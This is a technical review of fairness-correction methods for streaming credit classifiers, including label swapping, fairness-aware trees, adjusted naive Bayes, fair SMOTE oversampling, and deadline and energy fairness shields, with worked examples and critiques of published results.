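The best results came from a nearest-neighbour classifier on census data. Discrimination fell from 19% to 4%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. This classifier predicts from the previous chunk alone, so each correction takes effect immediately. Most of the other classifiers did better when they kept what they had learned than when they started again whenever they detected a gap.

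Later tests were much less favourable. Zhang and Zhao's version of the method still had a gap of 23% on the Adult data, and label swapping left an average gap of 0.198 in the FABBOO experiments. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the classifier, and correcting each chunk separately does not correct gaps from earlier chunks.

Label swapping is useful when the lender cannot see the classifier's scores, or cannot use an applicant's sex when making the decision. The method needs applicants' sex only for training. But it deliberately trains the classifier on false labels, such as marking 24 men who repaid as having defaulted, so it suits only a lender with good reason to distrust the original labels.

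### Choosing fairer splits in a tree

FAHT, which Zhang and Ntoutsi introduced in 2019, builds fairness into the tree itself. An ordinary Hoeffding tree chooses the feature with the greatest information gain, meaning the one that best separates positive from negative labels. FAHT multiplies this by a fairness gain:

fairness gain = size of the gap before the split − average size of the gap in the branches

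The average gives larger branches more weight. Suppose the labels at a leaf have a gap of 0.10. Splitting on income would leave an average gap of 0.08, and splitting on years in the current job would leave 0.04. If the information gains are 0.10 for income and 0.05 for years in the job, multiplying each gain by the reduction in the gap gives scores of 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 and 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. FAHT therefore splits on years in the job, although income predicts repayment better. On the Adult data, the ordinary tree split first on capital gains and FAHT split first on age.

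As an odd exception, FAHT uses the information gain alone when the fairness gain is exactly zero. A feature with no effect on fairness could then score 0.05, much higher than both features above.

A more serious problem is that equal label rates within branches don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose 40% of applicants in one type of job repay and 60% in another, with no difference between the sexes in either. The first job has 400 men and 600 women, and the second has 600 men and 400 women. Splitting on job type removes the whole label gap of 0.04, so it has the highest possible fairness gain. But if the tree then refuses everyone in the first job and approves everyone in the second, it approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a decision gap of 0.20.

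In Zhang and Zhao's experiments, FAHT reduced the gap from 24.1% to 17.2% on the Adult data and from 6.6% to 3.6% on the larger Census data. On the Adult data, it gave positive decisions to 1,030 women, compared with 814 for the ordinary tree. But on the Census data, it gave positive decisions to fewer women than the ordinary tree did (1,383 compared with 1,782), and the gap narrowed because men lost even more positive decisions than women.

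Zhang and Zhao's adaptive version, 2CFAHT, replaces the simple product with:

information gain × e^(γ × fairness gain)

The method's fairness gain adds up the branch gaps without weighting them by size, so small branches count as much as large ones. The method lowers γ when drift reduces accuracy more than fairness, and raises it when drift reduces fairness more. The exponential also removes the exception for a fairness gain of zero, which now leaves the score unchanged.

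On the Census data, 2CFAHT had a gap of 0.9% and an accuracy of 95%, but about 94% of people in this dataset have a negative label. Zhang and Zhao don't report recall, but the gap and the 1,501 women with positive decisions together imply that the tree gave a positive decision to only about 1.4% of people, so it found at most about 22% of the true positives.

A fairness-aware tree may suit a lender that needs a single readable model and has roughly balanced labels. When the positive label is rare, a tree that doesn't correct for class imbalance is a poor choice, even if its fairness gap is small.

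### Adjusting the counts in naive Bayes

The two-sided method by Badar and colleagues changes the counts that a naive Bayes classifier uses to calculate how an applicant's sex affects the odds of repayment. Suppose the record contains 300 women who repaid, 100 women who defaulted, 500 men who repaid and 100 men who defaulted. Women are 37.5% of repayers and 50% of defaulters, so the classifier multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.75 for a woman and by 1.25 for a man.

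Here λ is a correction rate, unrelated to FABBOO's decay factor. With λ = 0.001, each step moves 0.1% of the women who defaulted into the repaid count and 0.1% of the men who repaid into the defaulted count. If we ignore new applicants, about 9.5 women and 48 men have moved after 100 steps. Being a woman now multiplies the odds by 1.07, and being a man multiplies them by 0.96.

If the classifier's estimate of the overall repayment rate stays the same, this has the same effect as lowering the women's boundary from 0.5 to 0.41 on the old scores and raising the men's to 0.57. The method is thus closer to boundary adjustment than it appears. It gives no advantage to a lender that cannot use sex in decisions, but it needs no window of past scores.

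It also shows why fairness and class corrections belong together. On the Adult data, Badar and colleagues found:

| Version | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 76.7% | 79.4% | 0.389 |
| Fairness correction only | 62.2% | 74.2% | 0.002 |
| Both corrections | 76.4% | 78.6% | 0.0005 |

The class correction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the fairness correction. It uses nearly the same index as FABBOO, but increases the weight of only the label that is currently rare.

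The method's drift detector is less convincing. It signals a change when the index is more than 0.02 above its average over 1,000 cases. With a decay factor of 0.9 and 20% positive cases, a single positive case can raise the index from −0.60 to −0.44. The detector would therefore constantly signal changes in response to ordinary variation, and it could still miss a change in who repays if the overall share who repay stayed the same.

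### Adding synthetic cases

Continuous Fair SMOTE, by Lammers and colleagues, adds synthetic training cases for groups with too few. It adapts SMOTE, which creates each synthetic case by choosing a point between a real case and a similar one. C-SMOTE adds cases only for the rare label, while Continuous Fair SMOTE divides recent cases into four groups by sex and label and adds cases until each group makes up at least 24.5% of the total. Women who repaid then have about as much influence on training as men who repaid.

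Before the classifier trains on any case, real or synthetic, the method changes the recorded sex and discards the case if the prediction changes. ADWIN monitors the mix of labels and sexes. The window of real cases grows until ADWIN detects drift, then the method drops the older cases. Another detector resets the classifier if its error rises.

On the Adult data, the fair version reduced C-SMOTE's equal opportunity gap from 0.122 to 0.030 and its statistical parity gap from 0.308 to 0.202, but balanced accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.1%. On the KDD Census data, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.090 to 0.013, and balanced accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.1%.

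A separate comparison with FABBOO used an adaptive random forest (a group of trees that replaces its weak members), and Continuous Fair SMOTE had the best balanced accuracy on both datasets. On KDD Census it reached 83.0%, compared with 80.7% for FABBOO set to equal opportunity. But FABBOO had the smaller equal opportunity gap, 0.018 compared with 0.048.

Continuous Fair SMOTE roughly preserves the difference between the groups' true labels. It suits a lender that trusts its repayment records, wants similar error rates for men and women, and wants an applicant's recorded sex to have little effect on the decision. If the lender must achieve statistical parity or make up a past shortfall, moving the decision boundary is much more effective. The test streams were random shufflings of fixed datasets, so the method was not tested on real drift.

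When labels arrive late, synthetic cases could do harm after the market changes. Awad and Sengar (2026, *When Does Oversampling Help?*) point out that the method would keep generating examples of the label that was rare before the change, and so strengthen an outdated boundary. They compared 15 classifiers, including C-SMOTE but not the fair version, on six synthetic and six real streams with delayed labels. They also tried re-evaluation, in which the model learns from other labels and then predicts again any case whose own label has not yet arrived.

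Re-evaluation recovered much of the performance lost to delay when the data were changing. On the real streams, Awad and Sengar detected an additional benefit from oversampling in only one configuration. On the synthetic streams, however, C-SMOTE performed better overall than the forest without synthetic cases. Re-evaluation cannot stop a loan that a lender has already made, but it could identify refused applicants who deserve another look.

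## Overriding single decisions to meet a fairness limit by a deadline

Moving the boundary and changing the training can both shrink the gap, but neither guarantees that the gap will be within a limit on a particular date. A lender may need that guarantee if a regulator examines its record every quarter. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano and colleagues provide the guarantee with a fairness shield, a separate program that can override the classifier's decisions one at a time. Given a limit and a deadline of T decisions, the shield keeps the gap within the limit at the deadline, no matter who applies or in what order.

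For each applicant, the shield receives only the applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation. The cost can be the same for everyone, or it can rise with the classifier's confidence, which makes it lowest for borderline decisions. The shield then makes the final decision.

The limit applies to gaps in both directions, so unlike FABBOO, the shield protects men as well as women. It applies only at the deadline, so the gap can be larger before then. A lender can always meet the limit, because approving everyone or refusing everyone gives a gap of zero. Meeting it at the lowest expected cost is harder.

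### Working backwards from the deadline

Let v be the lowest expected cost of all overrides from now until the deadline, given the record so far. At the deadline itself:

v(record) = 0 if the gap is within the limit, and ∞ otherwise

Before the deadline:

v(record) = Σ P(x) × min{v(record if the shield follows the recommendation), c + v(record if the shield overrides it)}

The sum covers every possible next applicant x, defined by group, recommendation and cost c, and P(x) is the probability of x. The calculation starts with all possible records at the deadline and works back one decision at a time to the start. When a real applicant arrives, the shield picks whichever of the two options has the lower expected cost.

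The infinite cost enforces the limit. The current record also has infinite cost if any possible next applicant, however unlikely, would make the limit impossible to meet. The shield therefore avoids such records well before the deadline.

### A deadline after four applicants

Suppose the deadline is T = 4 and the limit is 0.2. The lender has approved two men, and the third applicant is a woman whom the classifier recommends refusing. The final statistical parity gap depends on her decision and the next one:

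| Fourth decision | Gap if the lender refuses her | Gap if the lender approves her |
|---|---|---|
| Man approved | 3/3 − 0/1 = 1 | 3/3 − 1/1 = **0** |
| Man refused | 2/3 − 0/1 = 0.67 | 2/3 − 1/1 = −0.33 |
| Woman approved | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 − 2/2 = **0** |
| Woman refused | 2/2 − 0/2 = 1 | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50 |

If the lender refuses her, no fourth decision can bring the gap within 0.2, so the shield has to approve her now. It must then approve the fourth applicant too. If each override costs 1 and the classifier recommends refusal half the time, approving her has an expected total cost of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while refusing her has an infinite cost.

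With such a tight limit, the first decision determines nearly all the others. Once the lender has approved one person, the shield must approve everyone else, except that it can refuse the fourth applicant if all four belong to the same group. If men and women are equally likely to apply, the shield overrides 1.44 of the four decisions on average. Cano and colleagues note that this all-or-nothing behaviour can occur when the limit is below 1/T, which is 0.25 here.

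With a longer deadline, the shield often has a choice. *Towards Responsible AI* gives a hiring example that also applies to lending. The deadline is 50 decisions, and the limit on the gap in approval rates is 0.2. After 48 decisions, the lender has approved 17 of 24 men and 12 of 24 women, a gap of 0.208. The next applicant is a man whom the classifier recommends approving.

If the shield approves him, the gap rises to 0.22, and to meet the limit it must approve the last applicant if she is a woman or refuse him if he is a man. If it refuses him, the gap falls to 0.18 and any last decision will meet the limit. If the classifier is equally likely to recommend approval or refusal next time, approving the man leads to an override half the time. The shield should therefore refuse him only if the penalty for doing so is less than half the average penalty for an override. If every override carries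 the same penalty, it should approve him and override the last decision if necessary.

The man's chances therefore depend partly on when he applies. With the same score, he might get a loan as the tenth applicant but be refused as the forty-ninth.

Planning for every possible order of arrival can also make the shield very cautious. Suppose the deadline is 100 decisions, the limit is 0.1, and the first 30 applicants are men, of whom the lender has approved 9. If the next applicant is also a man and the shield approves him, the following 68 applicants could be men and the last a woman. The men's approval rate would then be between 0.101 and 0.788, while the women's rate would be either 0 or 1, so the gap would exceed the limit whatever the shield decided. The shield must therefore refuse the 31st applicant, even though this order has a chance of only about 1 in 13,000 when a tenth of applicants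 are women. *Towards Responsible AI* acknowledges that planning for such unrealistic orders may be overly conservative.

### Why counters are enough

Treating every history separately would make the calculation impossible for any useful deadline. Even with a constant cost, each decision can happen in eight ways (two groups, two recommendations and two final decisions), so 100 decisions have 8^100, or about 10^90, possible histories.

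However, the final gap depends only on four counts, the lender's total applications and approvals for each group. Two histories with the same counts need the same future decisions and have the same v, so the shield can store one value for both. For T = 100, there are about 4.6 million possible sets of counts. This number grows no faster than T⁴, so the calculation is polynomial in T. Cano and colleagues' program took about one second and 30 MB of memory.

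Equal opportunity requires more counters. The program tracked applications and approvals among people with positive labels in each group, the number of people with negative labels, and the latest decision until its true label arrived. For T = 75, it ran in 1.5 seconds and used 1.3 GB. The method assumes that each label arrives right after the decision, which rarely happens in lending.

Even with polynomial growth, the calculation can take a lot of time and memory. A lender with 1,000 applications a month and a monthly deadline would have about 42 billion sets of counts for statistical parity. If time and memory grew in proportion to the number of sets, the calculation would take two and a half hours and about 270 GB. Shorter periods are more practical, but the lender then has to meet many deadlines in a row.

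### What happens if the assumed probabilities are wrong

The probabilities P(x) affect the shield's cost but not whether it meets the limit. An infinite cost multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so the shield avoids the same dead ends whether P(x) makes them likely or rare. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that the assumed distribution must allow exactly the same inputs as the real one. If an input that was assigned zero probability occurs, the guarantee can fail.

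In the four-applicant case, suppose the first applicant is a man whom the classifier recommends approving, and the shield is computed as if later recommendations were evenly split between approval and refusal. It follows the recommendation, with an expected 1.44 overrides later. If the classifier actually recommends refusing 90% of applicants, the shield makes 2.59 overrides on average because it has to approve nearly all the later applicants. A shield computed with the correct probabilities would override the first recommendation and refuse the man, then make only 0.29 more overrides on average. Both shields meet the limit in every run, but the first makes twice as many overrides on average.

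This is useful for an online classifier because its recommendations change with every update. The guarantee still holds after these updates, although the lender may want to recalculate the shield to keep costs down.

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues describe a gentler rule for keeping a single rate within a target range. It intervenes only when the chance of ending within the range without further intervention falls below a threshold, such as 95%. Wrong probabilities are more serious for this rule because it uses them to decide when to intervene. A lender that underestimated the classifier's bias would intervene too late and miss the target more often than planned.

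### Results for a single deadline

Cano and colleagues tested the shield in the short simulated runs described earlier, with deadlines of 100 decisions for statistical parity and 75 for equal opportunity. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing, and the protected attribute was sex, race or age. They trained one ordinary classifier and four designed to be fair, and simulated 30 runs for each setting.

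The classifiers that had broken the limit in 44% and 65% of cases never broke it with a shield. The proof predicts this, so the more informative result is how much accuracy fell.

The table gives the loss for the ordinary classifier at a limit of 0.1, as a percentage of its accuracy without a shield. The last column is the loss from giving everyone a negative decision, calculated from the classifier's accuracy and the share of negative labels:

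| Dataset and attribute | Loss, statistical parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Loss if every decision is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German Credit, sex | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

For statistical parity, the shield usually changes few decisions, except on Bank Marketing, where the smaller age group makes up only 2.6% of people. A run of 100 decisions includes two or three people from that group, so the group's approval rate can take only a few values, and the shield may have to change many decisions in the larger group to match that rate.

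The equal opportunity figures are much worse than they look. They are so close to the last column that the shield was probably giving nearly everyone a negative decision, which would also explain why the gap was zero in at least a quarter of shielded runs. On German Credit, approving everyone would have lost only about 7% of accuracy, so rejecting nearly everyone seems to have been the wrong extreme. This may have happened because the shield's assumed distribution made positive and negative recommendations equally likely, when 70% of the true labels were positive.

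Loosening the fairness limit reduced the loss. On German Credit with sex as the attribute, the equal opportunity loss fell from 54% at a limit of 0.1 to 25% at 0.2. Training the classifier to be fairer sometimes reduced the loss too. On Adult, a classifier trained to reduce the statistical parity gap between the sexes lost 0.4% of its accuracy to the statistical parity shield, compared with 1.9% for the ordinary classifier. But the loss depended more on the dataset than on the training method.

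### Three shields for repeated deadlines

A lender that is checked every quarter needs its cumulative record to be within the fairness limit at each check. Cano and colleagues propose three ways to do this.

**Static-Fair** uses the same single-deadline shield in every period and resets its counters to zero at the start of each one. Each period meets the limit separately, but the combined record may not, as in the earlier example where two windows with no gap had a combined gap of 0.8. The combined record is guaranteed to meet the limit if each group has the same number of applicants in every period or, for equal opportunity, the same number with positive labels.

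**Static-BW** also repeats one shield, but it keeps each group's approval rate within a fixed band instead of directly limiting the gap between groups. BW stands for "bounded welfare", where welfare means a group's approval rate. If the gap limit is 0.2, the band could run from 20% to 40%.

If a group's approval rate stays within a band in every period, its overall rate does too. The overall rate is a weighted average of the period rates, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. For example, if women's approval rate is between 20% and 40% in every period, it is between 20% and 40% overall, however many women apply in each period. If men's rate stays in the same band, the two overall rates can't differ by more than 20 percentage points.

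Static-BW needs enough people from each group in every period:

minimum number per group = 1/(width of the band), rounded up

When the allowed range of approval rates is 0.2 wide, the minimum group size is five. For any group of at least five people, some whole number of approvals gives a rate between 20% and 40%, and the shield can keep the rate in that range as more people arrive. With only two people, the possible rates are 0%, 50% and 100%, all outside the range.

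A small limit makes this condition hard to meet. At a limit of 0.05, each group needs at least 20 people in every period. If a period has 50 applicants and men and women are equally likely to apply, the chance that both groups reach 20 is 88% for one period but 28% for ten in a row. Once a period can no longer meet the condition, the shield stops intervening until the next period.

The band also has to suit the lender's overall approval rate. If good economic conditions lead the classifier to approve 60% of both men and women, a band from 20% to 40% forces the shield to refuse many of those approved applicants, even though there is no gap between the groups.

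**Dynamic** calculates a new shield at the start of each period, using the counts from the whole record so far. It can therefore correct a gap left over from earlier periods, or intervene less if the record is comfortably within the limit. Its guarantee requires:

1/(men at the end of the period) + 1/(women at the end of the period) ≤ limit + gap at the start of the period

This has to hold for every possible mix of new applicants. The two fractions allow for rounding, because the lender can only approve a whole number of people in each group and so may not be able to hit the exact rate needed.

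When one group is small, the lender may be unable to guarantee that it will meet the limit at the next deadline, even if the current gap is zero. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the lender has approved 1 of 2 women and 49 of 98 men. In the next period of 100 applicants, the first 99 are men. If the last is also a man, the women's rate stays at 50%, so the men's rate must finish between 45% and 55%. If the last is a woman, the women's rate becomes 33% or 67%, so the men's rate must be between about 28% and 38% or between about 62% and 72%. No set of decisions on the 99 men can keep the gap within the limit in both cases. Cano and colleagues use a limit of 0.1 in their version of this example, but at that limit a men's rate of 42% would work in both cases.

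### How the repeated shields performed

The researchers tested the three shields with the ordinary classifier, using ten periods of 50 decisions and 20 runs for each setting:

| Shield | Condition met, statistical parity | Limit met, statistical parity | Condition met, equal opportunity | Limit met, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
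| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair did well even though its condition never held. Static-BW has the more useful theory but did worse in practice because it stops intervening when a group is too small.

Dynamic was the most reliable, but the 100% figure for its statistical parity condition is hard to reconcile with the Bank Marketing data. After 100 decisions, the smaller age group would typically have two or three members, which would put the left side of the condition above 0.3. With a limit of 0.1, the condition allows at most 0.2 if the previous deadline was met. The researchers may have used a looser condition in their count than the one in their theorem.

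Dynamic also lost the least accuracy for statistical parity. At a limit of 0.1, it lost 0.5% to 2.1%, compared with 2.0% to 8.5% for Static-Fair and 6.0% to 11.9% for Static-BW. For equal opportunity, Dynamic lost 2.3% to 14.3%, while Static-Fair lost up to 62%. Static-BW's losses of 3.2% to 10.7% look moderate mainly because it was often inactive.

Most of Dynamic's losses came in the early periods, when the record was still short. When the record is long, the shield can miss new discrimination, as any cumulative measure can. If the lender has approved 30% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women, a Dynamic shield with a limit of 0.1 could let the classifier refuse every woman in the next period of 50 decisions. The lender would therefore still need a window monitor.

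None of the three shields can guarantee that the limit is met at every deadline, as a shield for a single deadline can. *Towards Responsible AI* reports that even Dynamic can fail in rare runs, and leaves open whether any shield can keep overrides to a minimum over an endless series of deadlines. It recommends static shields for fast decisions such as online advertising, where there is no time to recalculate, and Dynamic for banking, where a short wait between periods is acceptable. Cano and colleagues later developed energy shields, which use random overrides to steer the gap towards a long-run target.

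## Random overrides that steer the gap to a chosen long-run value

A shield built for a deadline need not shrink the gap any further once it is within the limit. If the limit is 0.15, a gap of 0.149 passes every check and can stay there for years. The energy shields that Cano and colleagues introduced in 2026 control where the gap ends up, but they don't guarantee that it will be within a limit on any particular date. They flip decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the gap moves away from a chosen value.

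### Two targets and an energy function

The lender first sets two target ranges for the cumulative gap. The running target, say −0.15 to 0.15, applies at every decision after the burn-in. The limit target, say −0.075 to 0.075, is where the gap should settle in the long run. The lender also chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ. With δ = 0.05, the gap must have at least a 95% chance of staying inside the running target from the burn-in onwards.

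The energy function ζ converts the current gap into a flip probability. Its value and slope are both zero at one point, called the pivot, and its value never decreases as the gap moves away from the pivot in either direction. When the gap is above the pivot, the shield flips each approval of a man and each refusal of a woman with probability ζ. It does not change the other decisions because they reduce the gap. When the gap is below the pivot, the shield instead flips refusals of men and approvals of women with probability ζ.

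Suppose the classifier recommends approval for 70% of men and 40% of women, which are the rates in one of Cano and colleagues' simulations. One of the two families of functions they suggest includes:

ζ(gap) = 1 − e^(−26.2 × (gap + 0.1)²)

The pivot here is −0.1. The shield then has the following effect on new applicants:

| Cumulative gap so far | Flip probability | Men approved | Women approved | Gap among new decisions |
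|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 25% | 79% | −0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 39% | 67% | −0.28 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 54% | 54% | **0** |
| −0.05 | 0.06 | 66% | 44% | 0.22 |
| −0.10 | 0 | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |

New decisions favour whichever sex is behind in the record, so the cumulative gap falls when women are behind and rises when they are ahead. The correction can be harsh, since a gap of 0.10 cuts men's approval rate from 70% to 25%. A flatter function would be milder but would let the gap vary more widely.

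### Where the gap settles

Above the pivot, a man gets a loan if the classifier approves him and the shield doesn't flip the decision. A woman gets one if the classifier approves her, or if it refuses her and the shield does flip the decision:

men's rate = 0.7 × (1 − ζ)

women's rate = 0.4 + 0.6 × ζ

gap among new decisions = 0.3 − 1.3ζ

The cumulative gap stops changing when new decisions have the same gap as the record. For a long-run gap of zero, 0.3 − 1.3ζ must equal zero, so ζ = 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Both groups then have an approval rate of about 0.54.

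In general, let d be the gap in the classifier's own recommendations and g the long-run gap the lender wants. The flip probability at g has to be:

ζ(g) = (d − g)/(1 + d) if d is above g

ζ(g) = (g − d)/(1 − d) if d is below g

Cano and colleagues prove that the cumulative gap converges to g with probability 1 if and only if this condition holds. The theorem assumes that the classifier's approval rates and the mix of men and women don't change.

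The proof has two parts. First, the gap among new decisions never rises as the cumulative gap rises, so the two can be equal at only one value. Second, each decision changes the cumulative gap by an amount roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far. The sum of these steps is infinite, so the cumulative gap can reach that value from any starting point, but the sum of their squares is finite, so the effect of random noise fades. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t.

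The gap settles somewhere between the pivot and the classifier's own gap, not at the pivot itself, because the flip probability there is zero and nothing counteracts the classifier's bias. In one simulation of the advertising platform, the platform picks the first company's advertisement 65% of the time, and the desired long-run share is 50%. Two of the shields have a pivot of 0.4. With ζ(x) = 2.7(x − 0.4)², the share settles at about 59%, and with ζ(x) = 1 − e^(−128(x − 0.4)²), it settles at about 45%. A lender should therefore start from the long-run gap it wants and choose a function that gives the flip probability needed to hold the gap there.

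If g is inside the limit target, convergence means that the gap will eventually enter that range and stay there, but no one can name a decision after which this is certain. A regulator who needs a guarantee for 31 March would still want a deadline shield.

### How many decisions change

The long-run share of decisions that the shield flips is:

share of men × 0.7 × ζ + share of women × 0.6 × ζ

With equal numbers of men and women, the shield overrides 15% of decisions. Out of every 1,000 applicants, it refuses 81 men the classifier would have approved and approves 69 women the classifier would have refused. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the share of decisions overridden, which is the distance between the classifier's gap and the long-run gap, here 0.30.

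When the groups are the same size, no other shield could close this gap with fewer flips. Each flip moves one group's rate by 1/500, so removing a gap of 0.30 takes 150 flips however the lender divides them. The same is true of the advertising share, where the long-run proportion of changed decisions equals the distance between the platform's own rate and the long-run share. Random flips can spread the changes more evenly over time, but they can't reduce the proportion below that distance.

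When the groups differ in size, the energy shield can change more decisions than necessary. If only 20% of applicants are women, it changes 15.7% of decisions, mostly by refusing men who would otherwise have been approved. A lender with enough money to lend could instead flip half of the women's refusals and none of the men's approvals, which would raise women's approval rate to 70% and change only 6% of decisions. The shield can't do this because it uses the same flip probability for both groups.

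### The bound on early decisions

The second guarantee concerns the running target. For a single rate, such as the advertising share, Cano and colleagues prove that:

P(outside the running target at decision t) ≤ e^(−ta²/32) + e^(−tb²/32)

where a and b are the distances from the long-run value to the two ends of the target. If the share settles at 0.5 and the running target is 0.4 to 0.6, both distances are 0.1. Setting the bound to 5% gives:

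2e^(−t/3,200) = 0.05, so t = 3,200 × ln 40 ≈ **11,800 decisions**

This is far too pessimistic, since even an unshielded platform that picks each company half the time will probably be inside the range after 100 displays. The figure of 11,800 also covers only one moment. To get a 95% chance of never leaving the range again, we have to add up the bound over every later decision, which raises the burn-in to about 37,600. For a gap between two groups of equal size, the single-moment figure is about 24,000, and it grows as the smaller group shrinks.

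As stated, the theorem also requires the running target to contain the classifier's unshielded rate or gap. A lender with a classifier gap of 0.30 and a running target of −0.15 to 0.15 does not meet this condition. The proof seems to require only that the target contain the long-run value, and several of the paper's simulations violate the stricter condition.

Because the bound is so loose at first, Cano and colleagues calculate the risk exactly up to a distant decision T and use the bound only after that. For a single rate, the chance that the next decision is positive depends only on how many decisions there have been and how many were positive. The calculation starts at decision T and works backwards. A record of these two counts gets the value 1 if it is outside the running target, since the failure has already happened. Any other record gets the average value of its two possible successors,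 weighted by their probabilities. The value at the start is the exact chance of leaving the target by decision T.

The researchers ran this calculation for up to 15,000 decisions. Precision improved exponentially as T increased, while computing time grew with the square of T. They also proved that a steeper energy function never increases the risk of leaving the target, so one can search efficiently for the flattest, least intrusive function in the family that keeps the risk below δ.

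The paper calls the procedure for two groups "virtually identical" but gives the exact calculation only for one rate. With two groups, the calculation soon becomes too large, as it does for deadline shields, so a lender would probably have to simulate several thousand streams and count how often the gap left its running target.

### When approval rates are unknown or keep changing

The formula for ζ uses the classifier's own approval rates, which the lender may not know. If these rates are fixed, the lender can estimate them from the classifier's recommendations before any flips, and adjust the energy function after each recommendation. Cano and colleagues prove for a single rate that the long-run value is still exactly the chosen one, because the estimate converges to the true rate. The theorem includes no bound for the early decisions. In a simulation, convergence was slightly slower than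 with a known rate.

The early error should be small for the lender too. After 500 men and 500 women, the lender's estimate of the classifier's gap has a standard error of 0.03. An error of that size would change the flip probability at a gap of zero from 0.23 to 0.21 or 0.25.

An online classifier's approval rates keep changing, however, and then no useful shield can guarantee convergence to a single value. A steep enough energy function can still keep a rate within a range in the long run. Consider the worst case for a low rate, in which the classifier refuses everyone. Every approval is then a flip, so the approval rate among new decisions equals ζ. The cumulative rate must rise whenever ζ is above it, and it can't settle below the point where the two are equal. The same argument gives an upper end:

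lower end: ζ(L) = L

upper end: ζ(R) = 1 − R

The width of this range depends heavily on the function. With a pivot of 0.5, ζ(x) = 4(x − 0.5)² guarantees only that the rate ends up between 25% and 75%. The steeper function ζ(x) = 1 − e^(−128(x − 0.5)²) guarantees 43% to 57%. Both guarantees hold no matter how the classifier changes, but only in the long run, so a bad update can still push the rate outside the range for a while.

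The proof covers one rate, but the same reasoning applies to the gap between two groups. In the worst case, the classifier approves every man and refuses every woman, so the gap among new decisions is 1 − 2ζ, where ζ is the flip probability. If the mix of applicants stayed steady, keeping the long-run gap below 0.1 would require a flip probability of at least 0.45 at that gap. That is a lot of random flipping to protect against a classifier that may never get so bad.

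A lender can guarantee a long-run approval rate if it is willing to ignore its classifier. *Algorithmic Fairness*, by Cano and colleagues, describes a rule that approves the next applicant if the approval rate is at or below its target and refuses otherwise. After t decisions, the rate is within about 1/t of the target under any change, but the decisions don't depend on applicants' merits.

### Results over 500 decisions

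Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with two of the earlier periodic shields: Static-Fair, which reuses one shield in every period, and Dynamic, which computes a new one from the whole record. They used the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data with three training methods, for 18 combinations of data, protected attribute and method. Each run had 500 decisions. The averages were:

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Final gap | Decisions overridden |
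|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield had the smallest final gap in 15 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were the three that used German Credit with sex as the attribute, where it made about one override or fewer per run. In one of these, the final gap was 0.095, outside the limit target of 0.075. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the long-run limit and doesn't guarantee a gap within the target after only 500 decisions.

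The shields had different goals, though. The energy shield had a running target of 0.15 and a limit target of 0.075, while the other two had only a limit target of 0.15. Dynamic met that target on average with a quarter of the overrides. Cano and colleagues say it intervenes less because it keeps the gap close to the edge of the running target, but its average final gap was only about half its limit target. A comparison with all three shields aiming for 0.075 would show more clearly what random flips add.

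The difference between 0.026 and 0.036 is also small in practical terms. A fair classifier that gave each of 250 men and 250 women a 25% chance of approval would show an average absolute gap of about 0.03 by chance alone. The comparison includes overrides but not accuracy, so we can't tell whether the energy shield's extra overrides were serious mistakes or harmless changes to borderline cases.

An earlier test in the same paper did give the older shields both targets in turn. It used a single rate of 30%, a running target of 40% to 60% and a limit target of 49% to 51%. Given the running target, the older shields intervened less than the energy shield but stayed near the edge of the range. Given the limit target, they met it but intervened more. The energy shield reached the same long-run range more gradually.

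### Chance in individual cases

With a flip probability of 0.23, the override will randomly reject almost one in four men whom the classifier approves. Two men with identical applications could apply on the same day and get opposite decisions, and the lender could not give the rejected man a reason that had anything to do with him.

Cano and colleagues argue for random flips on the grounds that deterministic shields are abrupt. A deterministic shield does nothing for most of the stream, then takes full control when the record is about to leave its target. If the first company has had 40 of 100 displays and the minimum is 40%, a deterministic shield must give it the next display, whatever the platform recommends. An energy shield would have started to intervene earlier and more gently, and the platform's recommendation would still affect the choice.

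This is a fair point about deterministic shields, which also depend heavily on luck. Under a deadline shield, a man can lose a loan because of who happened to apply before him. But the energy shield's response changes gradually with the record, and an applicant has more reason to care about how it responds to him. It does badly in that respect because it uses his sex and the classifier's recommendation but not his score, so an approved man with a score of 0.95 is as likely to lose his loan as one with 0.51.

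*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects objections to an older method, in which a lender randomises some decisions to equalise error rates. Two of the objections also apply here. The lender discards information it already has, and it chooses whose decisions to change by chance rather than by how uncertain each case is. A third objection is that no group gains, because the older method makes decisions worse for the better-treated group and leaves the other group's decisions unchanged. This objection mostly does not apply to energy shields, which raise women's approval rate from 40% to 54%, although some of the additional loans go to women who are likely to default.

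Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) show how arbitrary fixed odds can be in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. In their lending example, white applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one scoring 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant scoring 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one scoring 25. They propose letting the odds rise continuously with the score while keeping the groups' error rates equal.

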